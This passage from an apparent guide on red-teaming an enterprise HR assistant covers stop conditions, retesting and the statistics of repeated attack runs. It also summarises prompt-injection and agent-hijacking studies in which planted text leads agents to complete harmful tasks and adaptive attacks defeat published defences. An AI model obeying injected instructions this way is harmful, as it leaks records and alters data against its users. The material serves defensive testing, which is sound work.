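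The agencies' October practices list four layers to monitor: the model, the software around it, the host and the network. An executive at the security vendor Mitiga points out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this list leaves out identities, access grants and tokens. Mitiga has a commercial interest in security monitoring, and the agencies do cover access elsewhere, under least privilege. But the criticism is fair for role tests of the HR assistant, where the account behind a call may be the only sign that a lookup was forbidden. The tester should therefore watch those accounts during the test and check the logs afterwards.

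The agencies' definition of a control incident also excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an attacker instructed the system to take them. A company that copied this definition into its stop conditions would let the test continue after an injected instruction had changed a salary. The HR test should stop for any real effect outside the agreed scope, whatever caused it.

After a stop, the tester keeps the logs, including rejected tool calls. The National Law Review's summary of the practices recommends checking the monitoring, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown mechanism before restarting, and replaying the incident to see whether the improved controls would catch it. It also recommends notifying anyone whose systems the agent compromised. The contract should state who sends the notice, because the tester, the company and the model provider might each assume that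 another has sent it.

### What should trigger a retest

OWASP advises running AI security tests regularly, and at least before deployment. GSA requires an annual test of internet-accessible and high-impact systems. Annual testing is a useful minimum, but a company that changes its assistant's model the day after a test could wait a year to learn the effect. It should also retest after any change that could invalidate an earlier result.

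| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model version or settings, including temperature and reasoning | Allow and deny cases in the chat, and the tests with planted instructions |
| Standing instructions or guardrail | The same tests, with particular attention to false denials |
| New or altered tool | The comparison of visible tools, the direct calls, sequences that use the tool, and then the chat tests |
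| New role or changed rule | The approved matrix, followed by every direct and chat test that the change affects |
| Document store or its ingestion program | Searches as each role, removal of access, and planted instructions |
| Gateway, account or network rule | Direct calls, credentials, outgoing connections and the stop procedure |

Some of these changes add more work than they seem to. For example, if the company creates a role for payroll clerks, the matrix gains 12 cells for the four tools and two for the documents, and the tester has seven more interface checks to make. That one role adds 21 direct checks before any testing through the chat.

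The company also needs a way to notice changes it didn't make. If its contract lets the provider update the model under the same name, the company should ask for a fixed version or advance notice. It can run a small set of test requests in the chat every night, including some that should be allowed and some that should be denied. A sudden change in the results would be a reason to bring the tester back early.

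An incident should also lead to a retest. GSA has a separate type of penetration test for this, which can include the methods seen in the incident. If Aisha finds a way to read Tom's record, the tester should try it again after the repair, and then try it on the salary and leave tools.

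## Turning repeated test runs into a finding

Suppose the developer repairs the tool that let Aisha read Tom's record. The tester signs in as Aisha and asks for the record again, and the assistant refuses. How much that refusal proves depends on whether it came from code or the model.

### One refusal by code and one by a model

If code refused the request, one refusal is strong evidence, because code gives the same answer every time for the same inputs and state. The state includes the roles, the records, the code version and anything held in a cache. A single call covers only one set of inputs, so the tester also needs to try the altered parameters described earlier.

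A refusal is only one of many replies the model could have given. A model that gives out the record once in a hundred requests would refuse a single request 99% of the time, so one refusal hardly distinguishes it from a model that never gives the record out.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a model can refuse a harmful request once and answer it on another try. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model from 2023. With one reply per request, none succeeded. With 100 replies per request, at an ordinary temperature setting, a grading model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. Newer models may do much better, but one reply per request isn't enough for a tester to find out.

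### What counts as an attempt and as a success

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce a forbidden result. The tester has to define what counts as an attempt and as a forbidden result before the test starts.

The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt, which could be a message, a conversation or a whole series of tries at one goal. Suppose the tester writes 30 requests for Tom's record and sends each one in ten separate conversations. The assistant reveals the record in six of the 300 conversations, all from three of the requests. The success rate is 2% if each conversation counts as an attempt, or 10% if each request does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published attack success rates usually count goals reached, like the 10% here, although the name suggests a share of attacks.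 For the HR assistant, the simplest unit is one new conversation, with a fixed limit on follow-up questions and the records restored before each one.

The tester can judge whether an attack succeeded by what the assistant writes or by the attack's effect, such as a changed record in the database or Tom's invented salary in the model's input. OWASP says that checking for effects outside the model directly typically works better than scanning the model's output for signs of them.

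Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack can greatly overstate the success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a less widely used language, such as Zulu. By this measure, the attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases. When a grading model checked whether the reply answered the request, the rate was 2.7%. In one set of 50 replies, 31 only translated the request back into English.

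### The bound for zero violations

Suppose the tester makes n runs and sees no violation. Let p be the true probability of a violation in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n.

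| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the violation rate | Chance of seeing at least one violation if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 63% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | More than 99.9% |

The last column uses the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with p = 1%. With a 1% violation rate, more than a third of testers who stopped after 100 runs would report a clean result. It takes at least 299 clean runs to bring the limit below 1%.

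If the true rate were at or above the limit, a test of this size would show at least one violation at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

### 6,600 runs for the HR matrix

The HR assistant has 22 deny cases. Testing each one through the model 300 times takes 6,600 runs. If each conversation lasts 20 seconds and they run one after another, that takes about 37 hours, before the tester checks any allow cases for false denials. Sending each deny case directly to the enforcement point takes 22 basic calls.

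After 6,600 clean runs, the 0.99% limit holds at 95% confidence for each cell separately, but not for all 22 cells at once, because any of the 22 limits could be wrong. To be 95% confident in all of them, the tester can divide the 5% chance of error by 22, which raises the limit for each cell to 2.0%. Getting it back to 0.99% takes 610 clean runs per cell, or 13,420 in all.

The report should give a result for each cell. Combining all 6,600 runs gives a limit of 0.045%, but that limit applies only to the average failure rate across cells. One cell could fail 1% of the time while the others never failed, and the average would still be about 0.045%.

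Testers can reduce the work by making the direct calls first. If a direct call succeeds, the company already has a flaw to fix, and a few chat runs are enough to show how easily an employee could find it by accident. If the code blocks the call, testers only need the chat runs to look for other routes to the same data. The full 300 runs make most sense where the model is the only control and the company can't yet replace it.

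### Correlated runs and attackers who adapt

The bound assumes that the runs are independent, that the violation rate stays the same, and that the tester notices every violation. It also assumes that the tested requests are a fair sample of the requests that matter.

Repeating one request 300 times at temperature zero breaks the first assumption, because the replies will be nearly identical. If the tester uses 30 wordings ten times each, and all ten replies to a wording always agree, there are only 30 independent results and the limit rises from 0.99% to 9.5%. Using 300 different wordings once each is better, although wordings by one author may be similar. Stored memories and cached replies can also make one run affect another unless the tester clears them.

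The tester must also choose the number of runs in advance. A tester who repeats a batch until it comes out clean and reports only that batch can get a good result from a bad system. After a repair, the count can start again, but the report should include the earlier batch.

The assumption about fair samples fails when an attacker adapts. Suppose one wording in a thousand always works and the others never do. A tester who picks 300 wordings at random has a 74% chance of missing it. An attacker who changes each request based on the last refusal may find it and then succeed every time. Running more requests from the tester's list would give a more precise estimate of the success rate for that list but wouldn't measure what this attacker can do.

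### CAISI's experiments of January 2025

An experiment by NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), shows how large this difference can be. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking.

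In each scenario, the agent was working on an ordinary task for its user when it came across data containing instructions for a different, harmful task. CAISI counted a hijacking only if the agent completed the harmful task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models in AgentDojo at resisting such attacks.

CAISI and AISI developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the office tasks, then measured them on tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. The increase can't come from fitting the attacks to particular examples, because they were measured on separate tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. A tester who had run only the old attacks, however many times, would have reported about 11%.

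CAISI also found that repeating attacks across five harmful tasks raised the average success rate from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every case had the same 57% chance, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always succeed, so some cases must have been much harder than others. A tester therefore can't predict a persistent attacker's success by applying the formula for independent attempts to an average rate.

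### Rates measured since

Later models do much better, but repeated attempts still help attackers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. Researchers disagree about how success grows with the number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) rejects the simple power law that earlier researchers had fitted, so a tester shouldn't extend a curve from 100 attempts to 10,000.

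In July 2026, prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's benchmark had a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI's 81% comes from a different benchmark, so the difference between it and these figures doesn't measure progress.

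Attack success rates also depend on the model's environment. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical screen, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards around the model reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. None of these rates is an estimate for the HR assistant, which has its own tools and documents.

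The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. The model was presumably tested with safeguards, since Anthropic gives rates of about 4% without them. If the scenarios were independent and representative, zero successes in 129 would put the upper limit on the true rate at 2.3%.

CAISI has evaluated DeepSeek's models and helped analyse a large public attack competition. In the DeepSeek evaluation, agents using the company's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. A buyer also needs the underlying rates, because 12 times as likely could mean 1.2% compared with 0.1%, or 60% compared with 5%.

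### When a model does the grading

Nobody wants to read 6,600 conversations, so testers often have another model grade them. Its mistakes change the result. If α is the true violation rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real violations that the grader catches and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose the HR assistant violates the policy in 1% of runs, and the grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The measured rate is 2.9%. In 300 runs, the grader would flag about nine conversations, and six of them would be harmless.

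*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four grading models with human labels on replies from models under attack. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. But the sample makes them look worse than they would in ordinary use, because it included only replies that another automatic grader had marked as harmful. People agreed with that first grader on 1,437 of the 6,642 replies, or 22%. Such errors most inflate the apparent success of attacks that try thousands of variations, because each extra reply is another chance of a false alarm.

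Graders also miss real violations. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of a reply could raise the share of harmful replies a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. Such misses undermine the zero-violation bound, which assumes the grader misses nothing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly tells medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they trust a count of zero.

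Most of the HR test doesn't need a grading model, because a script can compare database entries and search for invented salaries. A model helps with answers that reveal something indirectly, such as "Tom earns a little more than you". The tester can mix 50 known disclosures into the conversations to see how many the grader catches. A person should read everything the grader flags and a random sample of what it passes.

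### Comparing two rates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They found that published studies often fail the first condition. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one, but it gave its own attack 392 replies per request and the older one a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies.

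The number of attempts allowed can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that places it inside a science-fiction story. The rewriting attack led 64% to 32% under the original settings. When they limited both to five candidate replies, which also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, the story led 66% to 16%. They used small models and 50 requests and didn't repeat the full experiment, so the exact figures may not hold. A buyer comparing two vendors' rates should still ask how many attempts each one allowed.

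Some sets of supposedly harmful requests also include ones that nobody should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about using dating apps in one such set. Role tests are less prone to this problem because the approved matrix lists which requests the system should refuse.

Testing only one configuration of an attack can miss failures, even when the measured success rate is accurate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the most successful version of an attack failed on some requests where other versions succeeded. If the company fixes only what that version exposed, the others may still work. The HR tester should therefore list every cell that failed under any version, as well as the highest success rate.

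### Rare failures that nobody can undo

CAISI's 57% average combined tasks as different as sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program, so a single rate can't show how serious a finding is.

Multiplying the failure rate by the cost of each failure works reasonably well for small mistakes. If the assistant wrongly approves leave in 2% of cases and each correction takes ten minutes, the company can calculate the staff time needed and decide whether to accept it. The method works badly for rare disasters, because the company may not be able to correct the first one. OWASP says testers shouldn't dismiss high-impact outcomes solely because they are rare. Its factors for rating an agent's failures include whether the effect is irreversible, whether it persists across sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and how much the agent can do on its own.

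A practical approach is to assess the severity of the effect first, as if it had already happened, and then use how often it occurred in the test runs and the number of opportunities for it to occur to decide how urgent the repair is. The table applies this to four possible results.

| Failure | Measured rate | Can the company undo it? | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana sees Piotr's leave balance | 5% | No, but the harm is small | Low |
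| Dana approves Piotr's leave | 5% | Yes, by cancelling the approval | Medium |
| Tom raises his own salary | 1% | Yes, fully until payroll pays it | High |
| The assistant emails a disciplinary letter to an outsider, if the company adds an email tool | 0.3% | No | Critical |

Irreversibility alone can't set the rating because, strictly speaking, every disclosure is irreversible, and the leave balance would then rank with the disciplinary letter. An alert may justify a lower rating for the salary change, because HR can reverse it before payday. It justifies a much smaller reduction for the letter, which has already left the company.

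A clean test may not be enough when a failure would have the most serious effects. After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 0.99%, close to the 1% rate that led to eight disclosures a month in the earlier example. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take almost 30,000 clean runs, and an adaptive attacker could still succeed more often. For these effects, it makes more sense to enforce the rule in code or have a person approve the action than to keep measuring the model.

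### A sample finding

The finding below describes the fault in Aisha's case before the repair. The numbers are invented. The interval is an exact 95% binomial interval, which is the equivalent of the zero-violation bound when a test finds violations.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An employee can read a colleague's personnel record |
| Policy | Employee, read personnel record, own team's: deny |
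| Direct call | Succeeded. With Aisha's session, the tool returned Tom's record, and a second call returned Piotr's |
| Rate in the chat | 4 of 300 conversations (1.3%), using 300 different wordings once each, with production settings and no retries |
| 95% interval | 0.4% to 3.4%, for requests like those tested. An attacker who adapts may succeed more often |
| Effect | The reply showed Tom's invented salary in all 4 conversations, and the tool's output also contained his absence notes. No data changed |
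| Cause | The code checks whether the role may use the tool but doesn't compare the requested record with the signed-in user. In the other 296 conversations, only the model's refusal prevented the disclosure |
| Severity | High. The company can't undo a disclosure, any employee can cause one, and the missing check affects every personnel record |
| Fix | Take the user's identity from the session, and refuse the call before it reaches the database unless the policy allows that user to read that record |
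| Retest | Direct calls for all 10 object-level deny cases and all 14 allow cases, then 300 new conversations |

The direct call belongs near the top because a reader who saw only "1.3%" might mistake the fault for an occasional lapse by the model. But the code fails every time it receives the forbidden call, and a change to the model or its instructions could suddenly raise the chat rate.

The direct call is also the best evidence that the repair worked. If that call is refused and one for Aisha's own record succeeds, the code now distinguishes the two records. Repeating the conversations gives weaker evidence. Suppose the first 300 conversations produced four violations and 300 new ones produce none. If the repair had changed nothing and the four violations were distributed at random among the 600 conversations, all four would be in the first 300 about 6% of the time.

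## Are adversarial testing methods for AI mature enough to be standard?

The finding about Aisha rests on a direct call that the code either allows or refuses, and on a rate from 300 conversations. A company could demand both kinds of evidence from every supplier of an AI product. Direct role and tool tests are mature enough for a buyer to insist that the product pass them. A buyer can also reasonably require prompt-based attack tests, in which the tester types or plants text to try to make the model break its rules, but nobody has agreed on what result should count as a pass.

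### Three meanings of "standard"

A test can be standard because organisations commonly do it, because testers follow an agreed procedure, or because a rule or contract requires it. The annual penetration test of systems that handle payment cards is standard in all three senses.

Adversarial testing is already common among large AI developers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) cites a survey of staff at leading AI labs in which 98% agreed that labs should hire outside red teams before deploying powerful models. Neither figure measures how many ordinary companies test the assistants they buy.

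AI red teaming can be common practice and still lack an agreed procedure. One firm may send a few thousand stored prompts to a model, while another spends three weeks trying to get a single assistant to leak a salary. Both can call their work "AI red teaming", so if the contract specifies nothing more, the buyer must accept either.

### Six criteria

The table judges three kinds of test against six criteria for a mature method.

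| Criterion | Role tests by direct call | Tool tests | Prompt-based attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined target: both sides know what counts as a failure | Yes, a deny case that succeeds | Yes for single calls, and for sequences once the company lists the results to prevent | Only if the tester names the forbidden results in advance |
| Repeatable procedure: another tester would get the same result | Yes | Yes for direct calls | Another tester can follow the same steps but may find different attacks |
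| Known coverage: the report can state what share the tester examined | Yes, every cell | Every tool and role, but only some sequences | The forbidden results, but not the possible wordings |
| Comparable results | Between versions of one system | Between versions of one system | Only with the same attacks, attempts and settings |
| Qualified testers | Good application testers | Application testers who understand delegated credentials | Hard for a buyer to identify |
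| Usable pass rule | Every cell matches the matrix | The software refuses every forbidden call | No agreed acceptable rate |

Role tests are relatively mature because the access matrix defines what to test, how much to cover and what counts as a pass. Two companies can't compare their results because their matrices differ, but this hardly matters to a buyer who wants to know whether its own rules are enforced. Tool tests are nearly as mature, though they are weakest on sequences of permitted calls.

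Attack tests have long been criticized as hard to repeat. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes manual attack testing as expensive, hard to reproduce and difficult to scale. It says fixed test sets make comparison easier but miss new failures. It reports that an automated search found more failures than manual testing and gave more reproducible results, but the comparison covered only one open model, GPT-OSS-20B.

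Demanding perfection from AI tests would be unfair, because conventional penetration tests don't meet all six criteria either. They are neither exhaustive nor consistent, but organisations require them because they find real weaknesses at an acceptable cost.

Conventional tests have one advantage. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers can usually reproduce and explain an ordinary security flaw and judge its severity. When a prompt produces harmful text, testers may not know how often it would work again, why it worked, or which other prompts would do the same. A developer who trains the model to refuse that prompt also can't easily tell what else the training changed.

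### The case for requiring attack tests now

The best evidence comes from two public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming challenge, which Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings with tools and rules. Forbidden behaviours included showing a patient's medical record to somebody else. In about 1.8 million attempts, participants produced over 62,000 policy violations and got every model to produce every type of forbidden behaviour the organisers had set.

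The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't taken part. The models broke their rules for 20–60% of the behaviours when given one attack per behaviour, and most broke them for nearly all of the behaviours when given ten.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked with staff from CAISI and AISI to analyse a later Gray Swan competition. The competition covered only indirect attacks, in which the participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios the agent also had to hide the attack from its user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They broke every model, but some far more often than others. The table compares the most and least resistant models.

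| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success rate when the organisers replayed attacks that had worked on any of the models | 2.5% | 45% |

A company choosing between these two models for an assistant that reads outside documents would want to know about this difference, and couldn't have guessed it from the models' general ability. Across the 13 models, resistance correlated only weakly with scores on a test of difficult science questions, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The main reason to require attack tests is that buyers would have little information about this risk without them. CAISI also concludes that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of models they might adopt.

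Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in deployment. Participants could read the whole conversation that preceded their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. An outsider attacking the HR assistant would know much less. But participants had only one turn, so the competition didn't measure attacks that build up over a conversation.

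The comparison between models is stronger evidence, but it also has weaknesses. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were included, although the organisers hid the models' names from participants and similar numbers of people attacked most of the models. Developers have since released models that resist attacks much better, as the rates for Claude Opus 5 in the previous section show, so a buyer needs newer results to choose a model.

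Results from attack tests can also help testers decide where to spend limited time. In the Agent Red Teaming challenge, attacks through outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. For the HR assistant, this suggests testing planted documents first. Anybody can send a job application, but only employees signed in under their own names can type into the chat window.

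A company doesn't need a research laboratory to benefit from adversarial testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. They also found ordinary flaws, such as an outdated component in an AI video-processing product that let them reach internal resources. Testers limited by contract to prompts would have missed that flaw.

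### Defences that passed fixed tests

The most damaging evidence against current practice comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers kept adapting their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

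The results were similar for very different kinds of defence. Two methods rearranged or marked the text in the prompt so that the model would pay more attention to the user's instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded against these methods as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks got past three of four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

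Nasr and colleagues organised a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

A supplier could therefore pass a fixed test with a defence that gives almost no protection against a determined attacker. If a law or contract specified the attacks in the test, suppliers would also have a reason to train their products on those attacks.

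This is a good argument against requiring a fixed list, but not against attack testing as such, and Nasr and colleagues want harder tests, not fewer. Their results have limits. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. The software that attacked the filters could see each filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally can't. But these advantages don't explain the whole result, because the human participants had only limited feedback and still found attacks in every case studied.

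An adaptive test needs a stopping point, since a tester could keep searching forever. For evasion attacks, which alter an input to make a model misjudge it, OWASP suggests testing for as long as the relevant attacker would be able and willing to continue. A curious employee might give up on the HR assistant after an hour, whereas someone paid to obtain its personnel records might spend weeks. The company has to guess how long each attacker would continue, but it can write its guesses into the contract so that readers of the results can see them and disagree.

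### Attacks that go out of date

A stored set of attacks loses value as models change, even without a clever opponent. The second competition shows that an attack's origin matters as well as its age. Attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. A tester using attacks collected from weak models could therefore give a stronger model a perfect score without learning much about it.

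Vulnerability scanners have a similar problem, since new flaws appear constantly. The payment card industry therefore requires quarterly scans with an up-to-date database. AI testers could likewise state the date and origin of their attacks. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every quarter.

However, an attack library is harder to keep current than a scanner, because people who find good attacks have reason not to publish them. The competition's organisers released 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because they didn't work on any of the closed commercial models. They shared the complete data only with government institutes, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open ones. This is responsible, but a tester who relies on the public set uses the attacks least likely to work on a commercial model. The organisers offer to run the full benchmark on request, which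 helps a buyer compare models but not test its own tools and documents.

Many successful attacks also failed, for no obvious reason, when the organisers reran them on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, which were relatively resistant, at least half worked again. Stored attacks therefore need to be run more than once too.

### Coverage and comparison

Nobody knows how many ways there are to word an attack, so a tester can't report what share has been tried. In the second competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, and participants showed no sign of running out of attacks even after thousands of attempts on each.

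Large numbers of attempts can also hide narrow testing. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, and those that used crowds of paid or volunteer testers gave them limited time. These testers tended to focus on risks where success came easily, and harder ones may have gone untested. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) calls the field "still in an early stage of maturity" and says testers should judge an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of single replies.

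Testers can't list every wording, but they can partly answer this objection by listing the results the company wants to prevent and measuring coverage against that list. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with possible harm and working back to the ways an attacker could cause it. For the HR assistant, the list would include the 22 deny cases, access to disciplinary letters, and sending confidential text outside the company. The report can then state how long testers spent on each result and whether they achieved it. This doesn't reveal how many attacks remain, but a buyer can at least see whether anyone tried to change a salary.

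Results are hard to compare even when the data are complete. Participants in the second competition could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submitted attacks. Both percentages are correct, so a vendor could report whichever suited it. Agreeing on the denominator would be an easy improvement because it needs no new research.

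### What a pass tells the buyer

The best-known criticism came in 2024, when Feffer and colleagues asked whether red teaming was "silver bullet or security theater". They compared six exercises, on models including GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria. Only half of the published accounts gave specific examples of harmful behaviour, and only one included a full set of attacks, 38,961 in total. Feffer and colleagues accepted that red teaming could be useful, but objected to presenting it as the answer to every worry about AI safety.

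The paper predates most of today's guidance for agents and mainly covers tests that looked for harmful text. It ends with a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, such as which version of the model the team will test and which safeguards are already in place. A team can answer many of them by following OWASP's procedure for setting the scope and reporting results, described earlier.

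There is still no settled answer to what counts as an acceptable result. Under OWASP's rule, a test fails if the organisation can't accept the severity of the harm, given how likely the attack is. OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks. The rule is sensible because a 1.3% failure rate does different harm in leave balances than in disciplinary letters. But two companies could apply it to the same result and reach opposite conclusions, so a buyer can't interpret a pass without knowing what risk the supplier was willing to accept.

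Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can never prove a defence robust, only fail to break it. After a series of runs in which no attack succeeds, a tester can calculate an upper limit on the attack success rate, but that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

A required test could also draw money away from better protection. Suppose a regulator demands an attack score and the HR assistant's company can afford ten days of testing. The company might spend nine days on hostile prompts and leave one for the direct calls, although a single missing check in the salary tool could do more harm than anything the prompts reveal. Anyone who requires attack tests should therefore also require role and tool tests.

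### What the critics disagree about

These critics disagree about whether AI needs its own testing methods and how much a test result can prove, but none of them argues that companies should stop attacking their own systems.

NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) argues that test methods built for predictable software fail on AI, but Spring and Bawa want AI testing to stay within the existing regime for software. NVISO's argument holds for the chat window and Spring and Bawa's holds for direct calls, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

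*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises testers for concentrating too narrowly on flaws in the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues share this concern and add that attacks on the model alone may not work against a finished product. They list standardisation among the field's open questions. They want organisations to report their methods and findings in a way that others can understand, but warn that any single framework is often too restrictive. An agreed reporting format may therefore be a more realistic goal for now than an agreed set of attacks.

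### Guides and standards in October 2026

Testers can now follow published procedures instead of inventing their own. OWASP's AI Exchange, the source of many steps in earlier sections, covers agents, document search and prompt injection. For structured attacks on agents, OWASP directs testers to the *Agentic AI red teaming guide*, which the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Exchange produced together in 2025.

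OWASP also has a separate AI Testing Guide. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* dates version 1.0 to November 2025. OWASP describes the guide as a standardised methodology with repeatable test cases for the application, model, infrastructure and data. This is closer to an agreed procedure than a list of risks is, but OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its category for work that is still developing. OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications, from December 2025, is a list of risks. It can help a tester decide what to look for but doesn't explain how to test for those risks.

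Formal standards bodies are moving more slowly. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025. It requires developers and operators to test a system before release or deployment, and recommends using independent testers with relevant skills. The requirements don't include a set of attacks or an acceptable failure rate, and they are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them mandatory.

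ISO has two related projects, ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats to AI systems and ISO/IEC 27091 on privacy. In 2025, OWASP reported that the AI Exchange's founder, Rob van der Veer, was working on both, as well as on European standards to support the EU's AI Act. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for agents, cites two IEEE projects, P3709 on technical requirements for agentic AI and P3777 on measuring agents' performance. The "P" marks a standard still in development.

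NIST is preparing overlays that adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses, including single agents and groups of agents. On 20 October 2026, the project page offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, so a federal buyer couldn't yet cite a finished overlay for an assistant with tools.

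"Super Intelligence" in that title is a new name for AI, not a more powerful technology. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in documents other than statutes. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. The order, printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, doesn't require agencies to change older regulations or contracts. Buyers looking for federal guidance will have to search for both names for some time.

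Qualifications for testers are less developed than testing procedures. OWASP wants testing teams to combine AI expertise with experience of attacking systems but doesn't name a certificate that would prove it. Training companies sell courses and certificates in AI red teaming, but these are too new for a buyer to learn much from them. Yet the choice of tester matters a great deal. In the second competition, a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with only minor changes, and in four of them every attack came from a single person.

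A buyer can check a tester's skill by planting a few weaknesses in the test copy. For the HR assistant, the company could remove one role check and add one document with the wrong access list. Testers who find neither probably won't find subtler faults.

### Which rules require these tests

Few rules explicitly require adversarial testing of AI, and those that do mostly apply to the companies that make models. The table lists the main examples, along with two requirements for conventional tests that may also cover an AI system.

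| Rule | Who must test | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
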